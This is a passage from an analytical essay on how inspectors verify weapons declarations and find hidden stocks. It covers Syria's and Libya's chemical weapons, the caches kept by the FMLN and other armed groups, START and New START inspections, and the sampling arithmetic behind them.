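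The early finds included decaying barrels that had been buried. Laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown product in samples that inspectors took from the barrels in August 2025, and a second agent in new samples from January 2026. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site that Syria had already reported to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Even when a government is willing to cooperate, items can go missing after they are reported and before inspectors arrive.

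The inspectors left Syria on 17 March 2026 because war between Iran and the United States and Israel had made the region too dangerous. In early May a team visited several high-priority undeclared sites in northern coastal and central Syria. It found what the OPCW described as dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, as well as chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents.

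Hit 96.7's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered* attributes the more exact figure of over 70 rockets and bombs to Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, who also reported raw ingredients for sarin. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) reports that the bombs were of the kind used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and the rockets of the kind used at Ghouta. This ties the find to the programme that Assad's government had denied, although a matching type does not show when a particular bomb was made.

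Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said the find confirmed that the former government had withheld information and "unsuccessfully attempted to mislead" his staff. The government did fail to convince the OPCW, which never accepted the declaration, but it kept the weapons from inspectors for as long as it was in power.

### Forty-two empty bombs

In June 2026 Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, some empty munitions and two storage facilities where it was keeping the new finds, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting that September.

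In August an OPCW team checked that the inventories matched the new declaration and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. These were the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction the OPCW had verified since 2014. The bombs were empty and belonged to the convention's Category 3, which Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons* (2026) describes as unfilled munitions and other equipment for releasing chemical weapons. If Katoub's count is right, at least 28 of the munitions found in May had yet to be destroyed.

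The most serious of the 19 open issues concern the agents themselves, and finding empty munitions does not settle them. In November 2025, the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* described the status, quantities and locations of any undeclared agents as unknown. Discoveries since then have resolved only a small part of that uncertainty.

The August procedure was also much the same as the 2014 one and had the same limits. The main reason for confidence in the new list is that inspectors can now go to places that are not on it.

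The Executive Council had restored Syria's rights in July, before any of this destruction and with many issues still open. Defence24 interprets the decision as recognition of progress rather than certification that Syria had disarmed, which seems right. Withholding those rights until every question was answered would have punished the new government for gaps it did not create and might never be able to close.

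The search was still producing results that autumn. On 24 November 2026, Sabrina Dallafior, Arias's successor, told the convention's member states that there had been "important progress" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). She added that early that month a team had identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to the Syrian state news agency SANA (*OPCW Praises Syria's Cooperation in Destroying Weapons*, 2026).

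### A government that does not know what it inherited

Katoub told an interviewer that he did not believe Syria would ever have a 100% accurate declaration. His doubt is worth taking seriously because his government has good reason to finish the job. A complete declaration requires someone who both knows the truth and is willing to tell it. Assad's officials knew a good deal and concealed it, while their successors want to disclose the weapons but have to search for them much as the inspectors do.

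Some of the evidence is permanently lost. Syria's foreign minister has said that the old government hid or destroyed records, and that land mines and damaged buildings slow the search. Israel bombed chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, and its foreign minister said the aim was to keep the weapons away from "radicals". The strikes may well have destroyed real weapons, but they may also have destroyed the labels, papers and layout that inspectors could have used to work out what had been there. Iraq's secret demolitions left the same uncertainty. Syria says the strikes have also forced inspectors to cancel visits, though nobody has independently confirmed how often.

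Assad's forces may have used some of the items behind the 19 issues, since they went on carrying out chemical attacks for years. Others may have burned in an airstrike, leaked into the soil or been taken by an officer who hoped to sell them. In June 2026, Nanar Hawach, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, spoke of a "far larger amount" still buried at sites that no one had reached. He may be right, but the OPCW has not said so, and he is inferring a buried stock from a gap in the records, the same kind of inference that misled people about Iraq.

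The OPCW (2026) has responded by reassessing the whole programme, with a complete inventory of its sites, equipment and munitions. This makes more sense than correcting the 2013 declaration item by item, because questions about an old list tend to focus on what it includes. A production line that Assad's officials left out entirely might never have become one of the 26 issues.

Russia was still objecting in September 2026. The National's *Syria breaks with Assad era as it begins destroying chemical weapon materials* (2026) reports that the Russian ambassador accused the OPCW's staff of dragging out the process for more than a decade and of hunting for "so-called concealed elements". The words "so-called" were hard to defend, because Syria had declared a concealed production facility three months earlier. The complaint about the length of the process has more merit. A search for undeclared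 weapons has no natural end, because finding one building empty doesn't prove that the next one is. Syria and the OPCW have discussed a joint plan with measurable milestones, which would at least let both sides know when they have done what they agreed to do.

### Libya's artillery shells

Libya had looked like a much easier case. Muammar Gaddafi's government agreed to give up its chemical weapons in a deal with the United States and Britain, and joined the convention in 2004. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, a larger amount of precursor chemicals, and more than 3,500 empty aerial bombs. Inspectors watched bulldozers crush the bombs that spring. Destruction of the mustard agent began only in 2010, and about half was gone when the 2011 uprising interrupted the work.

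After Gaddafi fell, the new authorities reported undeclared mustard agent and several hundred artillery shells filled with it. OPCW inspectors visited in January 2012 and confirmed that the shells were chemical weapons. The find added little to the declared stock by weight, but it mattered more militarily because the declared agent was in storage containers, while the hidden shells were ready to fire.

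Libya's declaration did not face the years of public dispute that Syria's did. Governments held Libya up as a model of voluntary disarmament, and much of what it did deserved that description. It invited inspectors in, it gave up most of what it had, and the destruction they watched was real. All of this could be true even if its declaration was incomplete.

### Why the known cases mislead

Both hidden stocks became known after the governments that hid them had fallen. Hawach says that in Syria, ten years of "red lines, sanctions and strikes" never brought the weapons into the open, but a change of government did. The evidence does not show that only a revolution can expose a hidden stock, and the small number of known cases does not show that hidden stocks are rare, because we know only of those that were exposed.

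Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 states complete a supervised destruction and 10 of them secretly keep part of their stock. Over the next twenty years, one in five governments falls, at the same rate among states that cheated and states that didn't, and each new government finds and reports any hidden stock. Eight governments fall, including two that had hidden stocks. The other eight hidden stocks remain undiscovered because the governments that kept them are still in power. Counting only the known cases would therefore put the share of states that cheated at 5%, when the true share is 25%.

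Counting only the governments that fell gives the right answer in this example, 2 out of 8, but only because the example assumes that hiding weapons and losing power are unrelated. A government that fears an uprising has more reason to keep chemical weapons and is also more likely to fall, so counting real collapses would probably overestimate how common hiding is. Gaddafi's and Assad's governments left undeclared chemical weapons behind, while Saddam Hussein's left only scattered old shells, but three cases are too few to estimate a rate.

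A new government also has more incentive to report a hidden stock than the government that hid it, because it can blame its predecessor and gain from the disclosure, rather than admit to breaking a treaty itself. Hawach describes Damascus as cooperating on chemical weapons in exchange for sanctions relief. A government can be brought to admit things while it is still in power, as Iraq was over its missiles in 1992, but inspectors had first collected evidence that made denial difficult.

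Hidden weapons are also easier to detect once they have been used. Syria's sarin left traces in craters and victims, so outsiders knew something was wrong with the declaration long before Assad fell. Libya's shells stayed in storage, so they left no such evidence. A state that hides weapons as insurance and never uses them is therefore the hardest to catch and the least likely to appear in any list of known cases.

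The UK government told members of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2025 that the OPCW had overseen the destruction of all the world's declared chemical weapon stockpiles. In the same speech, it accused Russia, whose declared stockpile was among those destroyed, of repeatedly violating the convention. Russia's government is still in power, so no successor has opened its depots or archives to inspectors.

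## How much do armed groups keep when they hand in their weapons?

Iraq, Syria and Libya had ministries, arms factories and foreign suppliers, which left some records for inspectors to find. A guerrilla army has usually bought, smuggled or captured its rifles and spread them among units that kept few records. When it makes peace, the officers who collect its weapons rarely have delivery records to check its declaration against, so they rely on rougher measures. In El Salvador, officers using those measures missed more than a quarter of the guns and most of the ammunition.

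### The garage in Managua

The Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN), an alliance of five guerrilla groups, fought El Salvador's government for more than a decade and signed a final peace agreement in January 1992. It promised to gather its fighters in 15 areas, give a UN observer mission an inventory of its weapons, and destroy those weapons. *Managing Arms in Peace Processes*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, reports that the fighters locked most weapons in stores with two keys, one held by a UN observer and the other by the local FMLN commander.

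Senior observers knew that the FMLN's inventory was too short. They accepted it anyway because the arrangement depended on figures the parties supplied. On 15 December 1992 the UN certified that the FMLN had destroyed everything on its list. According to UN Peacekeeping, the FMLN had become a legal political party the evening before.

On 23 May 1993, an arms cache belonging to the Popular Liberation Forces (FPL), one of the FMLN's five groups, blew up at a car repair shop in Managua, Nicaragua. Envío reports that an FPL politician first dismissed the group's connection to the cache as speculation, but a joint investigation proved it within days. The FPL then led investigators to 16 safe houses in Nicaragua, five of which held weapons, including 1,240 rifles and 19 surface-to-air missiles.

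The FMLN had to write a second inventory. Its five groups disclosed 114 caches inside and outside El Salvador. The UN's final total for the whole peace process was 128 caches: 109 in El Salvador, 14 in Nicaragua and 5 in Honduras. In August 1993 the head of the UN mission said the FMLN had surrendered only about 70% of its weapons by the previous December's deadline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Says Salvadoran Rebels Have Given Up Their Weapons*.

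The counts in *Managing Arms in Peace Processes* give a less even picture than that percentage suggests.

| | Destroyed or listed before the explosion | Destroyed after it | Share that came after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns and support weapons | 7,505 | 2,725 | 27% |
| Surface-to-air missiles | 54 | 20 | 27% |
| Grenades | 2,388 | 6,840 | 74% |
| Rockets | 32 | 108 | 77% |
| Explosives | 687 kg | 4,420 kg | 87% |
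| Rounds of ammunition | 382,971 | 3,649,635 | 91% |

The FMLN had kept about a quarter of its guns but nine-tenths of its ammunition. By the December deadline it had handed in about 26 rounds per weapon, less than one full magazine for a typical assault rifle. The hidden stock had more than 1,300 rounds per weapon. Handing in so little ammunition was odd for an army that had been fighting for years, and it could have prompted questions five months before the explosion.

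These totals are approximate. The study lists 350 rockets in the Managua houses alone, more than the grand total of 140, so the two figures probably cover different items under the same name.

### What the counts miss

A demobilisation also normally starts with the armed group's own list of its weapons. The FMLN's list was hard to check even for correctness, because its five member groups held arms of very different quality and at first did not let observers count them all. Under UN pressure they eventually allowed a full count, and the observers recorded serial numbers. But the observers could not use those numbers to check whether any rifles were missing, because nobody had a register of all the rifles the FMLN had acquired.

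Outside estimates are meant to fill that gap. In a 1995 interview, the UN's chief military observer, the Spanish general Victor Suanzes Pardo, said the second inventory was close to what he had originally thought the FMLN held. If so, his estimate was much more accurate than the declaration the UN certified, but he said this when he already knew the second inventory's results.

A material balance would not have shown whether the FMLN had kept weapons back. According to unofficial and press figures in the same study, the Salvadoran army captured between 4,000 and 7,000 individual weapons during the war. Subtracting those losses from the FMLN's acquisitions would alone have introduced an uncertainty of 3,000 weapons, more than the number of guns the FMLN had kept.

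Estimates of a group's arsenal can also differ widely. In 2001, ethnic Albanian rebels in what is now North Macedonia agreed to give their weapons to NATO. NATO set a target of 3,300 weapons and collected 3,875 within about a month, 17% more than its target. Macedonian officials claimed that the rebels had 60,000 or more, in which case NATO had collected at most about 6% of them.

Both sides had reasons to prefer their own number. NATO needed a target that the rebels would meet, and nationalist ministers wanted to show that the deal was a sham. The two sides may also have been counting different things. Crowds had looted army depots across neighbouring Albania in 1997, and many of the rifles they took ended up in private homes. A count of every illegal gun in the region would be far larger than a count of the rebels' own weapons, and neither count would show how many the rebels hid.

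In El Salvador, it was also hard to separate a group's stock from other guns in the country. The United Nations' *Informe del Secretario General sobre la Misión de Observadores* (1995) reports that many military weapons in civilian hands were unregistered. The government said it had seized about 2,000 of them since the start of that year, while almost none were surrendered voluntarily.

Where nobody trusts the estimates, officials often divide the number of weapons handed in by the number of fighters demobilised. A ratio of 0.2 suggests that most of the rifles have not been handed in, while a ratio of about 1 looks reassuring. The UN gave demobilisation certificates to 8,430 former FMLN fighters, including 1,018 disabled by the war. Just before the Managua explosion, the FMLN had accounted for 7,505 weapons, or 1.01 for each fighter who was not disabled. By this measure its disarmament looked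 almost complete, but it was still hiding 2,725 guns.

The ratio failed because it assumes that an armed group owns one weapon for each fighter. A group that has lost many fighters, or has stockpiled for a larger war, may own more. A poorer group may own fewer, and will then appear to be hiding weapons even if it hands in all of them.

The number of weapons handed in per fighter depends partly on who counts as a fighter. When the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) disarmed in 2017, the UN mission reported collecting 8,994 weapons. About 7,000 FARC members had gathered in the camps, which gives 1.3 weapons each. But the government eventually recognised roughly 13,000 people as former members, including part-time militia and prisoners, which gives only 0.7. Commanders can lower the ratio by adding relatives to the list of fighters to get them benefits, or raise it by leaving out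 the militia.

The FARC also told the UN about roughly 1,000 caches, and the mission emptied about 750 before its work ended. Unlike the FMLN's hidden stores, the remaining caches had been declared. But people who knew where to find a cache in a remote forest could still take the weapons before the government got there.

The quality of the weapons handed in is also a clue to how much a group has kept. In Angola in the mid-1990s, the rebel movement UNITA sent many men to UN camps with old or useless arms and kept its best troops and equipment elsewhere. Poor weapons are therefore a bad sign, though they may only mean that the group was poor. A group that hands in good weapons may still be hiding others. The FMLN gave up 54 surface-to-air missiles, among the most valuable items it had, but kept another 20 that were found later.

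The FMLN's help with landmines was misleading in a similar way. It shared its minefield maps in full, which helped clear more than 9,500 mines. But mines threatened its own supporters and were no use as a reserve, so its openness about them was little evidence of whether it was hiding rifles.

The UN institute also questioned six military observers from the mission. All six had worked on weapons inventories, but only two listed search operations among their regular tasks. One observer wrote that they "must know the real situation", rather than what the parties wanted them to know. Guilherme Theophilo, the officer who analysed the replies, thought intelligence work could have found the caches before an accident revealed them. This seems likely for some caches, since five groups had to store and guard weapons at more than a hundred places. However, if the mission had recruited informants inside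 the FMLN in 1992, it might have lost the access it already had.

### Northern Ireland's unpublished inventory

The Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA) would not accept a public surrender. It dealt with the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning, chaired by the Canadian general John de Chastelain. In September 2005 the commission announced that it had watched the IRA put its weapons beyond use and believed they were the whole arsenal. The Catholic priest Alec Reid and the Methodist minister Harold Good had also watched.

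The witnesses could confirm that the IRA had destroyed weapons, but not that it had destroyed all of them. Their confirmation mattered because unionist politicians had asked for photographs and the IRA had refused to allow them. To check whether the destruction was complete, the commission compared its inventory with British and Irish security estimates and found them consistent. It never published the inventory, so outsiders had to trust its word that the inventory matched the estimates, as well as its account of the destruction.

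Ten years later, after a killing in Belfast raised doubts about the IRA, the British government published an assessment by the police and the security service MI5. They judged that the Provisional IRA still existed in a much reduced form and still had access to some weapons, but that its leaders remained committed to peaceful politics.

The commission may have done its work well and still missed those weapons. Suppose security services estimated an arsenal at 1,000 rifles and could be wrong by 10% either way. A group that owned 1,050 and destroyed 1,000 would match the estimate and keep 50. Handguns are even harder to account for, because a member can keep one in an attic without telling anybody. In 2006 a separate body, the Independent Monitoring Commission, said that any weapons held back had probably stayed under local control against the leadership's instructions.

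### Why keep a reserve?

*The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) gives the best-known explanation of why rebels who want peace may still refuse to disarm. After a war between states, both armies can go home and keep their weapons. After a civil war, the rebels usually have to dissolve their army inside a country their enemy governs. They then can't punish the government if it breaks its promises. The government may intend to keep them, but it has no way to bind itself, and the rebels know this. Walter calls for outside guarantors who can protect the weaker side while it demobilizes.

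Her argument is about whether groups sign and carry out settlements, but it also explains why a group might hide weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group sees a 10% chance of betrayal after it disarms. If betrayed, it would lose 100 units if it were unarmed and 40 if it had a reserve, so the reserve is worth 6 units on average. If the reserve has a 20% chance of being found, and discovery would mean a loss of 20 units through lost trust and legal trouble, the expected penalty is 4. The group therefore keeps its reserve even though it thinks peace will probably hold. A guarantor who cuts the chance of betrayal to 5% reduces the reserve's value to 3, and disarming fully becomes the better choice. Better searches could have the same effect by raising the chance of discovery.

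The FMLN's behaviour fits this quite well. The government was late in transferring land to former fighters, removing officers accused of abuses and replacing the police. On 30 September 1992 the FMLN openly suspended its demobilisation until there were new dates for the overdue steps, and it acknowledged that it was keeping part of its force intact to pressure the government.

The secret caches are harder to explain as pressure, because a threat works only if the other side knows or suspects it exists. They make more sense as insurance against a real danger. In late 1993, after the caches had been destroyed, gunmen killed two senior FMLN leaders, which revived fears of the wartime death squads.

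Leaders may also sign for weapons they do not control. The FMLN's five groups had separate stores, and the Managua arsenal belonged to one of them. In Northern Ireland, the IRA's former quartermaster helped found the breakaway Real IRA in 1997 and took some of the IRA's weapons with him. A leader in that position can give an honest but incomplete declaration, and may not want to admit how little control he has.

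Some people keep guns to make money. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the Managua arsenal was found with 310 blank and forged passports from 22 countries and papers about kidnapping Latin American businessmen. The FMLN denied any link to the kidnappings. An outside guarantor will not persuade a fighter to hand in a rifle he means to use for robbery, so a peace mission needs to know why fighters are keeping their weapons.

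### Did the hidden weapons restart the wars?

Peace Accords Matrix's *Cease Fire*, part of a database on how peace agreements are carried out, records that weapons caches in El Salvador raised tension but did not lead to renewed fighting. It treats the death squads as the more serious threat to the ceasefire.

Some politicians wanted the FMLN to lose its status as a party. The UN Security Council agreed with the Secretary-General that this could badly damage the peace process, and the FMLN kept its status after it had disclosed and destroyed its remaining weapons. It won 21 of the 84 legislative seats in the March 1994 elections. President Alfredo Cristiani warned that his government would treat any weapons found later as a matter of ordinary crime, so the FMLN had amnesty only for the weapons it had disclosed.

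The Provisional IRA did not return to war with whatever it kept, and North Macedonia's rebels formed a party that joined the government in 2002. Fighting did resume in Colombia, but much of it involved FARC units that had refused to disarm. Iván Márquez, a former chief negotiator for the FARC, also took up arms again in 2019. The Real IRA killed 29 people with a car bomb in Omagh in 1998, seven years before the Provisional IRA finished disarming. In these places the danger came mainly from factions that had left the agreement, rather than from leaders using weapons they had hidden.

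In Angola, by contrast, UNITA's retained army was still under its leader, Jonas Savimbi, when full-scale war resumed in late 1998. He had kept far more than he needed as insurance, and he had diamond mines to pay for it. The FMLN had dissolved its units, sent its members into politics and lost its foreign backers, so it could not easily rebuild an army with 2,725 guns in scattered cellars. Counting weapons alone does not capture that difference. It seems more useful to ask whether a group still has the commanders, money and units to use the weapons it kept.

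### The PKK, Hamas and Hezbollah in late 2026

The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which fought Turkey for four decades, announced in May 2025 that it would dissolve. That July, a group of its fighters burned weapons in a cauldron in northern Iraq. TRT World's *PKK terror weapons go up in smoke* lists Turkish intelligence officers, Iraqi and Kurdish officials, politicians and journalists among those present. They could not tell from the ceremony what share of the PKK's arsenal had been burned.

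Turkey itself is checking the PKK's disarmament. TRT World's *A win for war on terror* quotes a ruling-party spokesman who said a team from Turkish intelligence and the armed forces would monitor the process, which he expected to take three to five months. It was still going on more than a year later. According to Watson's *PKK verkündet kompletten militärischen Rückzug aus der Türkei*, a law of August 2026 could free many PKK members, but only after the security authorities confirm that the group has dissolved and handed over its weapons, and the National Security Council approves their finding.

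The pro-government Daily Sabah's *PKK abandons more shelters in Iraq as terror-free Türkiye gains pace* (2026) reports that Turkish security sources announced in November that the PKK had left 14 more shelters in northern Iraq. An empty shelter may show that fighters have moved, but not what they did with their rifles. Turkish officials have strong reason to search carefully for a hidden stock. But if they rejected a true declaration, the PKK would have no neutral inspector to confirm it.

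Hamas had a more detailed agreement, but it produced fewer results. On 30 July 2026, Hamas and other Palestinian factions accepted a plan under which a Palestinian committee would take custody of their weapons. The Media Line's *What President Trump’s Gaza Deal Actually Says About Hamas’ Weapons* explains that the factions would help to identify and store the weapons, an International Verification Committee would monitor the work, and nobody could transfer the weapons to Israel. An Egyptian analyst told the outlet that Israel rejected storage. Stored weapons can be taken out again, so a correct inventory would not by itself prevent a breakout.

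The Gaza disarmament plan named a body to verify the weapons inventory before there was any sign that an inventory existed. The police were to hand in their weapons first. Hamas said it would give up its heavy weapons only if a Palestinian state was created (Associated Press, *Hamas says it will disarm if Israel halts strikes*, 2026). In October, the American teams preparing to choose places where fighters could surrender arms were still days from arriving (The Yeshiva World, *GAZA DISARMAMENT PLAN*). On 10 November the Israeli prime minister's office, which represents one party to the dispute, claimed that Hamas had not surrendered "a single weapon" (JNS, *Israel: Hamas must disarm before Gaza reconstruction begins*, 2026). Hamas restated its commitment to the disarmament proposal on 30 November, after Israel had approved the entry of an international force (DeCamp, *Hamas Says It's Committed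 to US-Backed Disarmament Proposal*, 2026).

In January 2026 the Lebanese army, rather than Hezbollah, declared the first phase of the group's disarmament complete in the area south of the Litani River, near Israel, though the army still had tunnels to clear there. A military official warned that the next phase would be much harder because Hezbollah had agreed to disarm only in that area, according to The National's *Israel warns Lebanese army efforts to disarm Hezbollah encouraging but not sufficient* (2026). Israel called the results far from sufficient.

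A site at Kfarra, south of the river, shows how much "complete" could leave open. Yeni Şafak's *Lebanese army rejects Israeli claims over Hezbollah disarmament* gives the army's account. Soldiers first entered the site in December 2025 but stopped work in March 2026, with weapons still inside, after Israel threatened to strike it. They resumed in August and closed the site on 16 October. Israel accused Hezbollah of moving arms out in the meantime, and the army disputed Israel's video evidence. The army said the ceasefire monitoring committee had documented its work, but this did not settle the dispute.

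In August, Israel and Lebanon agreed on Britain, Italy, Switzerland and Indonesia as possible contributors to a verification force, according to people interviewed for *UK, Italy among states considered to verify Hezbollah disarmament, sources say* (Cornwell and Gebeily, 2026). By mid-November they still had no independent mechanism that both accepted, and nobody had certified any of the first pilot zones as disarmed, according to an assessment by the Washington Institute, an American think tank, cited in Eurasia Review's opinion article *A Little Headroom In Lebanon*. *Hezbollah warns of ‘surprises’ as clashes with Lebanese army continue* (Houssari, 2026) reports that on 4 December the group's supporters and Lebanese security forces clashed in Beirut for a fourth day over the government's decisions on Hezbollah's weapons.

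## How do inspectors check that declared items are really there?

From the mid-1990s until 2020, with one short break, the United States and Russia gave each other lists of their long-range missiles and bombers and let each other's inspectors visit their bases to check the lists. They did this under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), in force from 1994 to 2009, and then New START, in force from February 2011 to February 2026. Inspectors have had more practice checking weapons declarations under these two treaties than under any other pair. In El Salvador, by contrast, UN observers recorded the serial numbers of the guerrillas' rifles but had no register to compare them with.

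### From the first list to the last bomber

Verification starts with a data exchange. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017), each side had 45 days from New START's entry into force to report its deployed warheads and its missiles and other delivery systems, deployed or not. The two sides put the figures in a database and updated it every six months. The database also gave types and locations, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, so inspectors knew what they should find at each base. In March 2022 Russia had 1,474 deployed warheads and 526 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*.

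Inspectors then compare the first list with what is at the bases. START had a special round of these baseline inspections in its first months, while New START used its ordinary yearly inspections. An error missed at this stage is hard to correct because every later figure builds on it. The UN's accounts of Iraq's chemical bombs had this weakness because they started from a total that Iraq supplied.

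Each missile and bomber also needs its own identifier, usually the serial number from the factory. Without identifiers, a country could show inspectors ten missiles at one base, move them overnight and show the same ten at another. With identifiers, any missile without a valid number is a violation, wherever someone sees it. They don't help inspectors find a missile that stays in a cave, but they make it risky to bring that missile out. A painted number is easy to copy, so identifiers work best on things that are large and hard to duplicate.

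For smaller items, inspectors use seals and cameras. A traditional IAEA seal is a metal capsule that closes over the ends of a wire looped through a lid or door. Inspectors record the random scratches inside the capsule before they fit it, and check them against that record when they remove it. The seal is very hard to open and replace without leaving a sign, though it doesn't stop anyone from opening the container. Cameras cover rooms where people have to handle the material. Together with regular visits, these devices give inspectors continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that an item they once counted has stayed where it was. They can then check a seal in minutes instead of measuring the contents again. Missiles on alert can't be kept under foreign seals, so New START relied on identifiers, visits and messages instead.

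Inspectors return at short notice to sites they choose. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, and both used all 18 in 2011, according to *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, a 2012 US State Department paper. At most ten of the 18 could be at bases with deployed weapons. The visiting team named the base only after landing in the country, and the hosts then had to stop moving missiles there. The hosts told the team how many warheads each missile at the base carried. The team chose one missile, and the hosts opened its nose section. The inspectors then counted the reentry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back down through the atmosphere, under covers that hid the warheads' design.

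START, the older treaty, assigned each missile type a fixed number of warheads, so counting launchers gave a maximum rather than the actual number. A missile assigned ten warheads counted as ten even if it carried six. Under New START, inspectors could check how many warheads a missile carried. They could also count the weapons on bombers and confirm the number of launchers held in reserve, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

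Inspectors had no right to count warheads in storage, because New START did not limit them. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) cites expert estimates of roughly 4,000 warheads each for the United States and Russia, with about 1,700 deployed in each case, so more than half of each arsenal lay outside the treaty. New START counted each bomber as one warhead however many weapons it could carry, so a country could have 1,700 deployed warheads and still comply with the limit of 1,550.

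Between visits, the two sides notified each other of movements and changes. They exchanged 1,800 notifications in the treaty's first year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The United States, for example, had to report whenever a heavy bomber left the country for more than 24 hours. These notifications kept the database current and gave each side a way to catch a lie, because a satellite might photograph a missile on a railway wagon when its owner had reported no move.

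Under START, American monitors stayed continuously at Votkinsk, where Russia builds its mobile missiles. The Bush administration agreed to end this, and Russia refused to bring it back under New START. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that Russia instead had to give 48 hours' notice before any missile left the plant, so that American satellites could watch. This was a weaker check than monitors at the gate, who could count every missile that came out, because it depended on Russia to send the notice and on a satellite to catch any missile that left without one.

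The last check is to watch an item being destroyed or made unusable for its old purpose. Under START, the US Air Force cut B-52 bombers into pieces in the Arizona desert and left the wreckage in the open for Russian satellites to photograph. Converting a weapon is cheaper but harder to verify. In New START's first year, the Air Force held a one-time exhibition to show Russian officials that its B-1B bombers could no longer carry nuclear weapons. The exhibition verified the conversion only at that time, so Russia needed later visits to know that nobody had reversed it.

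### How many items must inspectors open?

Inspectors can seldom open everything, so they check a random sample. Imagine that the army with the 1,000 shells has hidden some of them and put dummies in their place at the depot. Let N be the number of declared items, d the number that are false and n the number that inspectors check. If they always recognise a dummy when they open one, their chance of finding at least one is

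1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(N, n) is the number of samples of n items that inspectors could draw from N, and C(N − d, n) is the number of those samples that contain no dummies. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of missing every dummy. If two of five crates are dummies and an inspector opens two crates, she could choose any of ten pairs. Three of those pairs contain only genuine crates, so she has a 30% chance of missing both dummies and a 70% chance of finding at least one.

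For a depot with 1,000 declared shells, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Dummies among 1,000 shells | Shells to open for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 29 |
| 50 | 57 |
| 10 | 258 |
| 5 | 450 |
| 2 | 777 |
| 1 | 950 |

If an army replaces a tenth of its 1,000 shells with dummies, inspectors will probably catch it in a morning, because they need to find only one of the 100 dummies. If there is only one dummy, their chance of finding it equals the share of shells they open, so they have to open 950 for a 95% chance.

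The size of the whole stock matters much less than the share that is false. If 1% of the shells are dummies, inspectors need 258 checks for a stock of 1,000 and 294 for a stock of 10,000. They can also open fewer shells if they accept a lower chance of finding a dummy. For a 50% chance of finding one of ten dummies among 1,000 shells, they need to open only 67. That might be enough to deter a government with a lot to lose if caught.

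An inspector who recognises a dummy only 80% of the time needs roughly 320 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten dummies, rather than the 258 she would need if she never missed one. If there is only one dummy, even opening every shell gives her only an 80% chance of finding it. The sample must also be random, because a guard who can steer inspectors towards the front rows of the depot can put all the dummies at the back.

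New START's few inspections look more useful in this light. If 50 of Russia's 526 deployed missiles and bombers had carried more warheads than declared, checking ten at random each year would have given a 64% chance of finding at least one in the first year, and 95% over three years if Russia left the extra warheads in place. If only one had been overloaded, the chance of finding it would have been about 2% a year. This calculation treats all 526 as a single pool, whereas inspectors chose a base before they chose a missile, but it shows why the United States could accept so few visits. A few extra warheads on one missile would hardly change the balance between two countries with more than a thousand each. The Union of Concerned Scientists accordingly judged the system for mobile missiles by whether it could detect a "militarily significant breach", which is much easier than detecting every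 breach.

Checking declared shells would not reveal the 100 shells in the barn from the first example. All the declared shells in that example were genuine, so d is zero and the formula gives a detection chance of zero, however many of them inspectors open. Serial-number checks on declared AI chips would likewise miss undeclared chips.

### What is left after New START

The inspections ended well before the treaty did. Both sides paused them during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia barred American inspectors in August 2022, complaining that its own inspectors lacked equal access. The State Department replied that Russia had everything it needed to inspect American sites. In January 2023 the department found Russia in violation of the treaty.

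Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that without visits, the United States could no longer precisely verify how many warheads Russia had deployed. The State Department still thought that Russia had probably been below the 1,550-warhead limit at the end of 2022, and that any earlier excess had not been militarily significant. American officials could be fairly confident partly because they had learned what Russia's forces looked like from years of visits and data exchanges. This knowledge becomes less useful as Russia builds new missiles and retires old ones.

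In February 2023 Russia suspended its part in New START. It missed the data exchange due on 1 March and stopped sending notifications the same month. Both governments said they would keep to the limits, but neither could check the other's promise by counting warheads. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, there had been no inspections for almost six years.

No treaty or inspection system has replaced New START. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits in place, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that the two governments were not in talks. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have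 begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

Each country still has its satellites and intelligence services. Satellite images show missile silos, submarines in port and bombers on a runway, but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. New START also forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites, and that ban lapsed with the treaty. If the two countries negotiate a successor, they will need a fresh baseline, because neither has told the other about missiles it has built, moved or scrapped since early 2023. The old database would still help, since they could match identifiers on surviving missiles to it.

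### Iran's missing count

A gap of several years in the record matters more when a single item can be dangerous. Iran stored its most highly enriched uranium in small tagged cylinders as uranium hexafluoride, a compound that enrichment plants process as a gas. Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Rauf (2025), who used to head verification policy at the IAEA, points out in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* that the agency had an accurate count of the cylinders, sorted by quantity and enrichment.

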